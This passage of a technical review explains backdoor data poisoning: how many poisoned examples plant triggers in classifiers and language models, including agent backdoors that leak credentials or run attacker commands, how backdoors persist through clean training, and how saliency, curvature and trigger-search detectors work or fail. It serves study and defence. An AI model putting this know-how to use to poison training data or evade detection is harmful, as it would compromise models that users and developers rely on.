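|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 72% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 53% | 81% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 94% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 95% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

Tripling the share of poisoned examples doubled the backdoor's success rate in the ResNet-18 after 10 epochs and had less effect where the rate was already high. Clean accuracy changed by half a point or less. The larger network and longer training both raised the success rate, most clearly with 5% of examples poisoned.

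These success rates are low compared with those of other attacks that used less poison. One likely reason is that the trigger was meant to move each class to the next one, as in the harder digit experiment of *BadNets*, so the networks had to combine the trigger with the picture's content. They also started from weights already trained on other pictures, and 10 epochs of fine-tuning gave them little time to learn a new rule. The results are useful for comparing 5% with 15%, but they don't give a general threshold.

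Cinà and colleagues reduced each curve to one number, its slope at β = 0 rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, to predict vulnerability without retraining the classifier on the poisoned data for every setting. For the simpler classifiers, this slope reflected the effects of regularisation and trigger size. For the networks, where they estimated it from a small increase in β, it was almost useless. For the ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, it was 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poison, although the success rates were 42% and 88%. The rescaling squeezes all steep slopes into values close to 1. The slope also describes only how learning begins, so it is a poor guide to the final result.

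### A single poisoned example

If a stronger trigger can replace poisoned examples, one sufficiently large example might be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that it can be. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed an attacker who knew every training example or the exact distribution of the data. Theirs requires only general facts, such as the size of the training set, a limit on the length of the ordinary examples and the training method. (The length of an example is the square root of the sum of its squared input values.)

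By the theorem, a regularised linear classifier trained on the poisoned data will, with high probability, give the attacker's label to every clean input once the trigger is added. If the clean data never vary in the trigger's direction, the poisoned and clean classifiers also give identical answers on clean inputs. The weights then split into two perpendicular parts, one that fits the clean data and one that fits the poisoned example, and clean inputs have no component along the second. Peinemann and colleagues tested this by adding an input value that was zero in every clean example, and the two models' predictions on 100 test inputs matched to two decimal places.

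Outside that special case, the length of the single poisoned example must grow in proportion to the size of the training set. The proof allows for the worst case, in which all the clean examples push against the trigger weight and the poisoned one has to outweigh them together. For 50,000 pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, the theorem requires an example several thousand times as long as the longest ordinary one. No image file could contain it, because pixel values have an upper limit.

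The square-root law for linear classifiers gives a much smaller figure because it allows the clean examples' pushes to cancel. For one poisoned example in 50,000, a poison fraction of 0.002%, the law gives about 158 noise units. If the noise were equal in all 3,072 directions, that would be roughly three times the length of an ordinary example. The law assumes unlimited data, so it is only a rough guide for a single poisoned example, but it suggests that the theorem's bound is far from tight.

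Peinemann and colleagues added one poisoned example to each of seven datasets, which had about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples each and included spam messages, phishing sites, handwritten digits and photographs. In the classification tasks, the linear models and networks they trained gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed about the same but sometimes fell modestly. For spam, CIFAR-10 and a set of voice measurements from Parkinson's patients, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest ordinary one.

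However, the trigger used at test time was often larger. On CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest ordinary image, measured as vectors, which pushes pixel values far outside the range of a photograph. Peinemann and colleagues also do not examine whether a filter for unusual examples would catch the poisoned one.

Their theorem for networks applies to very wide layers that have no constant terms and whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Such networks learn few new features, so the theorem doesn't cover the trigger detectors behind the quarter-power law.

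## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

In most of the classifier experiments, the training set had a fixed size, so doubling the number of poisoned examples also doubled their share. Developers train larger language models on more text, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. If whether a backdoor forms depends on the share of poisoned text, larger models need more poisoned documents, but if it depends on the number of documents, the same few should work at every model size.

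Earlier work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. A 0.1% share of that model's training data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

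### Training 72 models from scratch

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on the recommended amount of text for each size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

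Each poisoned document consisted of an excerpt of ordinary text followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. This behaviour is easy to test during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would show up only once the model had learned to refuse them.

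The test uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

Perplexity is 50 when 50 tokens are equally likely at every step. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text had visibly degraded by then. This average does not show how many passages the trigger worked on, so it is a looser measure than an attack success rate.

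With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned share of the training data cannot explain these results on its own. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or one document per billion tokens. For the smallest model, 100 documents made up about 0.0014%, almost nine times that share, and produced no backdoor.

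The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all models, especially with 500 poisoned documents. By any stage, each model had seen as many of them as the others had, but very different amounts of clean text.

These experiments don't settle whether clean text has no effect, or whether it dilutes the poisoned documents and larger models make up for this by learning more from each example. Training the smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text helps to separate these explanations, but it covers only a fourfold range.

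### Changing the share but not the model

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a single model, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had published copies from many points in its training, so the team could resume training from the halfway point. The new backdoor switched the model's output from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded at similar rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, even though some had seen up to 50 times as much clean data as others.

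The amount of clean text that came before the poison made no difference either. They started from points about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's original training, then trained on nothing but poisoned examples at the same learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each update. In all three cases, the backdoor worked well after four batches. (A batch is the group of examples that training uses for one update of the weights.)

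Four of these batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than the 250 documents in the first experiment. The two experiments tested different behaviours, but density within a batch also mattered when the behaviour stayed the same. Models needed more poisoned examples when these made up 50% of a batch than when they made up 10%. With 1,024 examples per batch, 512 poisoned examples produce one update at 50% and about five at 10%. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. When poison is rare, nearly every poisoned document falls in a different batch, so there are about as many poisoned updates as poisoned documents.

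### Can feature learning explain the constant count?

Under the quarter-power law of Seddik and Seddik, feature learning reduces the effect of dilution but does not remove it. From the smallest to the largest of the 72 models, the 250 poisoned documents' share of the training data fell about twentyfold. To make up for this, the attacker would need a trigger 2.1 times as strong with feature learning and 4.5 times as strong with fixed features, but the trigger phrase was the same at every model size.

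With an unchanged trigger, feature learning does not help, because when poison is rare the contributions of the linear part and the detector are both proportional to p, so a twentyfold fall in the poisoned share divides both by 20. A very strong trigger would avoid this because its effect would already have levelled off, but then 100 documents should have been enough to create a backdoor in the smallest model, where the poisoned share was higher. Larger models might respond more strongly to the same phrase, which would act like a stronger trigger, but neither paper measures this.

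The theory also describes weights that have reached the lowest loss. But pretraining usually uses each document once, so the result depends on how far a limited number of updates can move the weights.

The linear classifier shows how this could make the count decisive. Like the corner pixel in *BadNets*, a rare phrase never appears in clean examples, so they do not change its weight. Suppose the signal weight stays at 0.5 and each batch of B examples contains at most one poisoned one. With learning rate η, every poisoned batch moves the trigger's contribution to the output a fraction r = ηa²/B of the remaining way toward 1.5, where the poisoned examples have no error left on average. After k poisoned batches, the contribution is

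1.5 × [1 − (1 − r)^k]

This formula does not include the number of clean examples. With r = 1%, the contribution passes 0.5 after 41 poisoned batches, which is enough to flip the average triggered input. This is true whether a thousand or a million clean batches lie between the poisoned ones.

The formula also predicts that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The formula overstates this effect, since it predicts a 16-fold reduction. It also fails to predict the penalty for dense batches, because with plain gradient descent, five poisoned examples change the weights about as much in one batch as they do spread across five. Adam and similar methods rescale each update, which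 might account for the penalty.

### The count in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model with a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the dataset included one harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and none that didn't.

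In GPT-3.5-turbo, the switch to German reached 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers searched by computer for a simple formula that fits the results, where N is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^N)

According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples. The formula is less reliable for absolute numbers. For the smallest dataset, it predicts 80% success with about 32 examples, which is below the measured range. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data.

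In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Their backdoored model carried out the user's request but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker whenever the date in its instructions fell in a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the share of data that was poisoned.

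This supports the view that the number of poisoned documents matters, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. It also shows that the number needed depends on the behaviour, and that no exact number separates success from failure. Four runs with the same mix of data but different random starting conditions ended with nearly equal training loss, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

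The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the model misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. This was true of only 7 of the 27 successful runs in which most examples were poisoned. Without enough clean examples, the model learned the bad behaviour but did not reliably tie it to the date.

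### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* reports cases in which poisoned examples have almost no effect until clean ones are added. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed one copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included the name Michael, which served as the trigger. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from a copy without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when given the control prompts.

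Longer training does not explain the change. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of updates still produced 0% German answers, and even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the peak was lower and occurred with a slightly higher share of poisoned lists, so the exact peak is uncertain.

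The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so either could predict German. Regularisation favours the task because it is the larger feature, and a small change in its weight is enough to fit the data. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, so the model would not be expected to answer them in German. Clean lists include the task without the German influence, which makes the name the better predictor.

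A ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, turns this into a formula. With N poisoned examples and M clean ones, the share of the trait that carries over to ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + G/N + G/(A + qM))

A and G measure how strongly the penalty limits learning from the task and from the trigger, in units of training examples. The factor q is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The paper uses A = 50 and G = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. As M grows, the last term approaches zero and L approaches 1/(1 + G/N), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

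The formula fits several other results. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German answers, and removing the name from every example eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested. German answers also still required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced 18% German answers at the end of training, and 1,500 produced 70%.

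Near this minimum, too much clean data weakened the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 50,000 clean lists each peaked at 16%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42% and 62% with up to 400,000 clean lists. Batch size also mattered. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced no German answers, while two of three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. Small batches give nearly every poisoned example its own update, so under the theory of Souly and colleagues they should have worked at least as well as large ones. The number of poisoned updates therefore does not by itself determine how strong the backdoor becomes, at least for this unusual kind of poison.

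The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Llama, each poisoned example already had a clean counterpart, a harmful question without the trigger. Their poisoned pretraining documents also showed the unwanted output directly, whereas the number lists did not. However, *Homeopathic Learning* also found weaker versions of the effect when the training examples showed the bad behaviour directly. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a special instruction. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When poisoned examples made up only 20% of a training set of the same size, the figure was 15.7%. Someone who tested the suspicious examples separately could therefore wrongly conclude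 that they were almost harmless.

### What later training does to the backdoor

A backdoor usually fades with further training on clean data, whereas in the linear formula it would last forever because clean data never affects the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, attack success fell slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three mixtures were too few to reveal a pattern. Clean training also soon stopped phrases resembling the trigger from setting off one of the backdoors, as they sometimes had at first.

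Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced attack success almost to zero. Training that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much faster. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened the language switch, and a similar procedure almost eliminated it in Pythia.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that lasted much better. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, a backdoored agent would run a program the attacker chose. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's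 command, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company name, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The clean training taught the agent to use commands. Unlike the German questions with English answers, it probably never contradicted the rule about the trigger. The amount of poison was also far larger than 250 documents.

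The final success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so larger models seem to learn more from the same poisoned data. This makes it more plausible that the constant count across the 72 models partly reflects two effects that cancel each other out.

A rare string of characters worked far less well as the trigger. In one run of the largest model, the attack's success rate fell from 20% with 0.1% of the training data poisoned to 1.4% with 0.0005% poisoned (2,500 documents). The number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. But 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, and here that many rarely produced the more complex behaviour.

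### The harm to ordinary performance

Poison also makes a model slightly worse at predicting clean text, and this harm does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean models of the same size and training length. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law:

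perplexity increase ≈ C·p^b

A smooth theory would give b = 2, because a small share of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to p, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of that distance. The drop in clean accuracy in the two-weight classifier grew with p² for the same reason. But in the language models, b was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

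Halder and colleagues attribute this to training that stops before the weights converge. Changing the weights in some directions barely affects the loss, so training moves them very slowly in those directions. With longer training, the model learns more of the clean signal along these directions, but the poisoned data also shifts the weights further, and the balance between the two effects can produce a fractional exponent. They found many such slow directions in a model with 168 million weights, but their explanation of full-scale training still depends on several assumptions.

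If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the clean text grows 20-fold, the harm to ordinary performance should be 20 times smaller under a power law with b = 1 and 400 times smaller with b = 2, but the gibberish backdoor remained effective over a range of that size. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than most backdoor studies and caution that the exponent may change when the share is very small. Even when the share is 0.1%, the harm can be too small to notice. The 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues poisoned at that share averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

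## How input importance is computed and drawn

When poisoning lowers accuracy too little for anyone to notice, the owner of a network needs another way to look for a backdoor. One way is to use an importance map, or saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it affects the output. For a photograph, the scores form a second picture of the same size, bright where the score is high. If a red square caused the network to label the photograph "dog", the square should be bright in the map.

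Different methods can give different maps for the same network and input. The two-weight linear classifier shows why, because we can work out every score by hand. With p = 20% and a = 2, the poisoned data gave it a signal weight of 0.36 and a trigger weight of 0.30. The average triggered input from class −1 is (−1, 2), so the output is

0.36 × (−1) + 0.30 × 2 = −0.36 + 0.60 = +0.24

The signal contributes −0.36 and the trigger +0.60, so the trigger decides the answer.

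### Weights drawn as a picture

The pictures of digit weights that showed the patch in the corner are importance maps of the simplest kind:

importance of pixel i = wᵢ

Drawing one needs no input at all, but it works only for linear models, where each pixel has a single weight.

Even in a linear model, the picture shows a trigger's location more reliably than the relative importance of its pixels. When Granziol and Flynn used a 2×2 trigger patch on handwritten digits, adding one of the four pixels to the regression lowered its mean squared error by 0.855. Adding the other three changed the error by only about 0.0001, because all four were bright in the same images. The data therefore barely determined how to divide the weight among them. The full fit gave them equal weights, while a calculation that added one pixel at a time predicted unequal ones.

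### The input gradient

For networks, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the weights with the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. Close to a given picture x₀, the score S for a class behaves approximately like a linear classifier:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of S at x₀

The method takes one picture and one class. A single backward pass through the network, similar to the one that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the slope for every input value. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the steepest:

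importance of a pixel = largest |∂S/∂x| among its colours

The bright pixels in a gradient map are those where a small change would affect the score most. They may not be the pixels that produced the score. In the two-weight classifier, the gradient is 0.36 for the signal and 0.30 for the trigger on every input, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. The map therefore highlights the trigger feature even on clean inputs, and ranks it below the signal even on inputs where the trigger determines the answer.

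People who debug linear models usually look at each weight times its input value instead, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out. The equivalent for a network is gradient times input:

importance of input i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For average inputs to the two-weight classifier, the two methods give these scores:

| Input | Output | Gradient: signal | Gradient: trigger | Gradient × input: signal | Gradient × input: trigger |
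|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class +1 | +0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | +0.36 | 0 |
| Clean, class −1 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Triggered, class −1 | +0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.36 | +0.60 |

Gradient times input marks the trigger only where it is present, although clean inputs also get a small trigger score because of noise in x₂. The scores add up to the output. But an input value of zero always scores zero, so the map can't show a black patch if black pixels have the value zero.

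In a network, the gradient changes with the input. For the quadratic neuron trained with p = 5% and a = 4, the slope along the trigger is 0.053 + 0.106x₂, which is 0.05 on an average clean input and 0.48 on a triggered one. The plain gradient therefore responds to the trigger when the model has a trigger detector. Gradient times input, however, gives the trigger a score of 1.91, although the trigger raises the output by only 1.06. The score is too high because the method applies the slope at the triggered input to the whole distance from x₂ = 0, and the slope is smaller along the way.

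Both methods can also give no importance to an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no importance, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. If a trigger pushes a network's output onto a similar flat stretch, both maps can fail to show the trigger.

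### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients correct both errors by averaging the gradient along a path. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It blends the baseline into the picture in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average by the total change in each input value:

importance of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + r(x − x′)) dr

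Here r runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough.

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct value, 1. For the quadratic neuron, the average slope along the trigger is 0.265, and 4 × 0.265 = 1.06, which is also the trigger's exact effect. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

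Integrated gradients was designed from a list of desirable properties, because its inventors couldn't find an experiment that would distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved network. According to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), the method meets two requirements that earlier methods had neglected. If an input differs from the baseline in only one value and the output changes, that value must get a non-zero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same maps.

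Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that theirs was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced them with four new results, each showing that only this method has a certain set of properties. But a map that satisfies all of these properties can still be hard to use for finding a trigger.

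Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) describe several such difficulties in *Xplain*. With a black baseline, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so a black trigger again scores zero. Much of the path may also cross regions where the model's output barely changes, and the gradients there carry little information about the decision. The method scores each pixel separately, although a trigger may work only together with its surroundings. In one of their examples, a patch at the top right changes the answer from "tree" to "forest" but has no effect at the bottom right. They report that integrated gradients still mark the patch as important there. Their version adds noise along the path and uses a second baseline.

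### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds its map from a layer inside the network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a small grid of numbers that shows where in the picture the filter responds. Grad-CAM runs one picture through the network and records these grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, usually in the last convolutional layer. It then averages the gradient of the class score S over each grid and uses the averages as weights:

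gₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σ gₖ·Aₖ)

Setting negative values to zero leaves only the regions that support the class. The last step enlarges the map to the size of the picture, often to display it as a coloured overlay.

The map can't be sharper than the grid. In a standard ResNet with 224×224 pictures, the last grid has 7×7 cells, each corresponding to 32×32 pixels, so a trigger of a few pixels appears as a blob at best. Averaging over the grid also treats a filter as equally important wherever it responds, which is wrong for a trigger that works only in one corner.

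Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed:

importance of region R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Sliding a plain square across the picture produces a map of these drops. In the two-weight classifier, setting x₂ to zero on the average triggered input lowers the output from +0.24 to −0.36, which restores the correct class. The drop of 0.60 is the trigger's whole contribution.

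Occlusion is slow, since a 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224×224 picture requires 729 runs of the network. The size of the square also matters, because part of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. In Granziol and Flynn's digit regression, the full 2×2 patch changed the answer to 0 on 98% of the images. With one pixel missing it still worked on 88%, with two missing on 48%, and with three missing on 13%. Covering one pixel at a time would make each seem to contribute about 10 percentage points, although the four together contribute 97. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that in any test that alters pixels, the score may drop simply because the network has never seen such a picture.

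### Why a small trigger should be bright

Granziol and Flynn's paper, from May 2025, gives a reason to expect the gradient to be largest on the trigger. They use the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. Suppose a trigger raises the loss, measured against the true label, by ΔL, and does so by changing k pixels by an amount b each. If the loss rises in a straight line, then

average slope over the trigger's pixels = ΔL / (k·b)

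For example, suppose a network with ten classes gives a triggered digit a 99% probability of being the target class and divides the rest equally. The true class gets 0.11%, so the loss rises from almost zero to about 6.8. If the trigger turns four pixels (k = 4) from black to white (b = 1), its strength is a = b√k = 2 and the average slope is 1.7. A trigger of the same strength spread over all 784 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.07. The average slope is then 0.12, so the map is 14 times fainter.

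Natural features are usually spread over many pixels, so a small trigger should stand out from them. In the two-weight classifier, the signal weight (0.36) is larger than the trigger weight (0.30). But if the signal is spread evenly over 784 pixels, each pixel gets 0.36/28 = 0.013, while each pixel of a four-pixel trigger gets 0.30/2 = 0.15. The trigger would be about 12 times as bright as the signal in a picture of the weights.

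But the loss often doesn't rise in a straight line. When a network confidently classifies a clean picture, the loss is near its minimum and the gradient is near zero on every pixel, including those where the trigger would go. Granziol and Flynn discuss this problem for networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs, and argue that the curvature of the loss should reveal the trigger in these networks instead.

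### Curvature along the trigger

For a small change v to the input, the loss changes by approximately

L(x + v) − L(x) ≈ v·∇L + ½ v·(Hv)

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches or shrinks without turning it, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. An eigenvector has one number per pixel, so we can draw it as a picture.

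If the gradient is zero and the trigger still raises the loss by ΔL, the second term must account for the whole rise. For a trigger that points along an eigenvector, this gives

eigenvalue = 2ΔL / a²

In a clean network, the trigger barely changes the loss, so the curvature in its direction is close to zero. Poisoning should therefore add a large new eigenvalue whose eigenvector points along the trigger. In the digit example, that eigenvalue would be 2 × 6.8 / 4 = 3.4. Granziol and Flynn assume that the trigger doesn't overlap with directions that already have large curvature in the clean network.

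For a given rise in the loss, the eigenvalue depends only on the trigger's strength. The brightness of the trigger's pixels in the picture is set only by how many there are, because an eigenvector has a length of 1. Each pixel gets 0.5 in a four-pixel trigger and 0.04 in a trigger spread over 784 pixels.

In a linear classifier with squared loss, each entry of H is the product of two weights. H has a single non-zero eigenvalue, s² + t². Its eigenvector is parallel to the weight vector, so drawing the eigenvector is the same as drawing the weights. With p = 5%, a = 2 and no noise along the trigger, poisoning raises this eigenvalue from 0.25 to 0.79.

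Earlier researchers looked for backdoors in the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In the same example, this matrix's largest eigenvalue rises only from 2 to 2.01, because with a linear classifier and squared loss, the matrix depends on the inputs but not the labels. Granziol and Flynn found a similar contrast in a logistic digit classifier, where poisoning barely changed the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix of second derivatives but greatly increased that of the input matrix.

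With noise along the trigger, at p = 20% and a = 2, this sign of the backdoor disappears. The input eigenvalue is 0.22, lower than in the clean classifier, and its eigenvector is still closer to the signal than to the trigger. The classifier nevertheless gives the attacker's answer on 70% of triggered inputs. The trigger outweighs the signal on the average input once a·t exceeds s, but it contributes more to the curvature only once t exceeds s.

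In later work, Granziol proves a related result for kernel regression, where the curvature a trigger creates grows with the square of the trigger's effect on the output. As the backdoor weakens, the curvature therefore fades faster than the effect. In nonlinear models, the factor that links the two can also be close to zero, so a backdoor can work well without any visible sign in the eigenvalues.

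### From digits to language models

Granziol and Flynn drew the eigenvectors for their softmax regression on digits, whose trigger was a small cross. The top eigenvector clearly showed the cross. The second looked the same as the clean classifier's top eigenvector, as we would expect if poisoning adds a new direction above the existing ones. The loss along the trigger direction closely followed a quadratic curve.

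To disable the trigger, they then blurred each image around the eigenvector's ten brightest pixels. After blurring, the poisoned classifier gave about 86% of triggered images the same label as a clean classifier did. Blurring didn't reduce accuracy on images that the poisoned classifier had already got right.

Larger networks gave less clear results. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue was well above the others when much of the data was poisoned. As the share of poisoned data fell, this gap closed and the eigenvector stopped resembling the trigger well before the attack stopped working. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The eigenvector identified the trigger most precisely on the digits, less precisely on CIFAR-10, and least precisely on ImageNet.

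Granziol found the same delay in further experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At some high poison fractions, the attack still worked but the top eigenvector no longer matched the trigger, because the trigger had moved to a different eigenvector. In one CIFAR-10 series, the top eigenvector matched the trigger best at p = 1% and 3%, but the second eigenvector matched it best at 2%. Anyone who draws only the top eigenvector could therefore miss the trigger. Random cropping and flipping of the training pictures also sometimes made the trigger appear in the wrong place.

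Granziol and Flynn had not tested triggers that slightly warp the whole picture. People find this warping hard to see in the photographs, but it surprisingly left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector even at p = 0.1%. Granziol calls this observation anecdotal.

Granziol and Flynn also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer harmful questions only when the prompt contained a password. They scored each token by the size of its part in the top eigenvector. The password's five tokens ranked between 57th and 97th, whereas all five ranked below 30,000th in the clean model. But the top-ranked token, a hyphen, scored about 40 times as high as any of them, so someone reading down the list would have no reason to single them out. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the password, far more than in a typical poisoning attack.

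### Searching for the trigger without a triggered input

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion can show a trigger only in a picture that contains it, and the network's owner may never have seen one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) needed only the network and some correctly labelled clean pictures for their method, *Neural Cleanse*. They reasoned that getting a network to label every picture "dog" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but a change no larger than the trigger is enough if a backdoor targets that label.

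Their search learns a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and 1 replaces it with the pattern:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

minimise: loss(f(x′), target class) + λ·(sum of m)

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts m and Δ. The first term pushes the clean pictures toward the target class, and the second keeps the pattern small. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern converts more than 99% of the pictures. It repeats this for every class, which yields one candidate trigger per class, and then checks whether any candidate is unusually small:

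anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Wang and colleagues flagged a class if its candidate was smaller than the median and its index was above 2. They tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for the matching clean networks. Most of the false alarms came from a network that recognised 1,283 faces, where the test flagged 23 other classes along with the real target.

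In four of the networks, whose training data contained 10% to 20% poisoned examples, the recovered patterns were in the right place but smaller than the original triggers. They covered the equivalent of 12 of the trigger's 16 pixels for digits, 14.7 of 16 for traffic signs, and 171 of 576 for one of the face networks. The two-weight classifier suggests a reason. With p = 5% and no noise along the trigger, the training trigger had a strength of 2, but a change of 0.66 along x₂ is enough to flip the average input from class −1. A search that penalises size therefore favours the smaller change over the full trigger.

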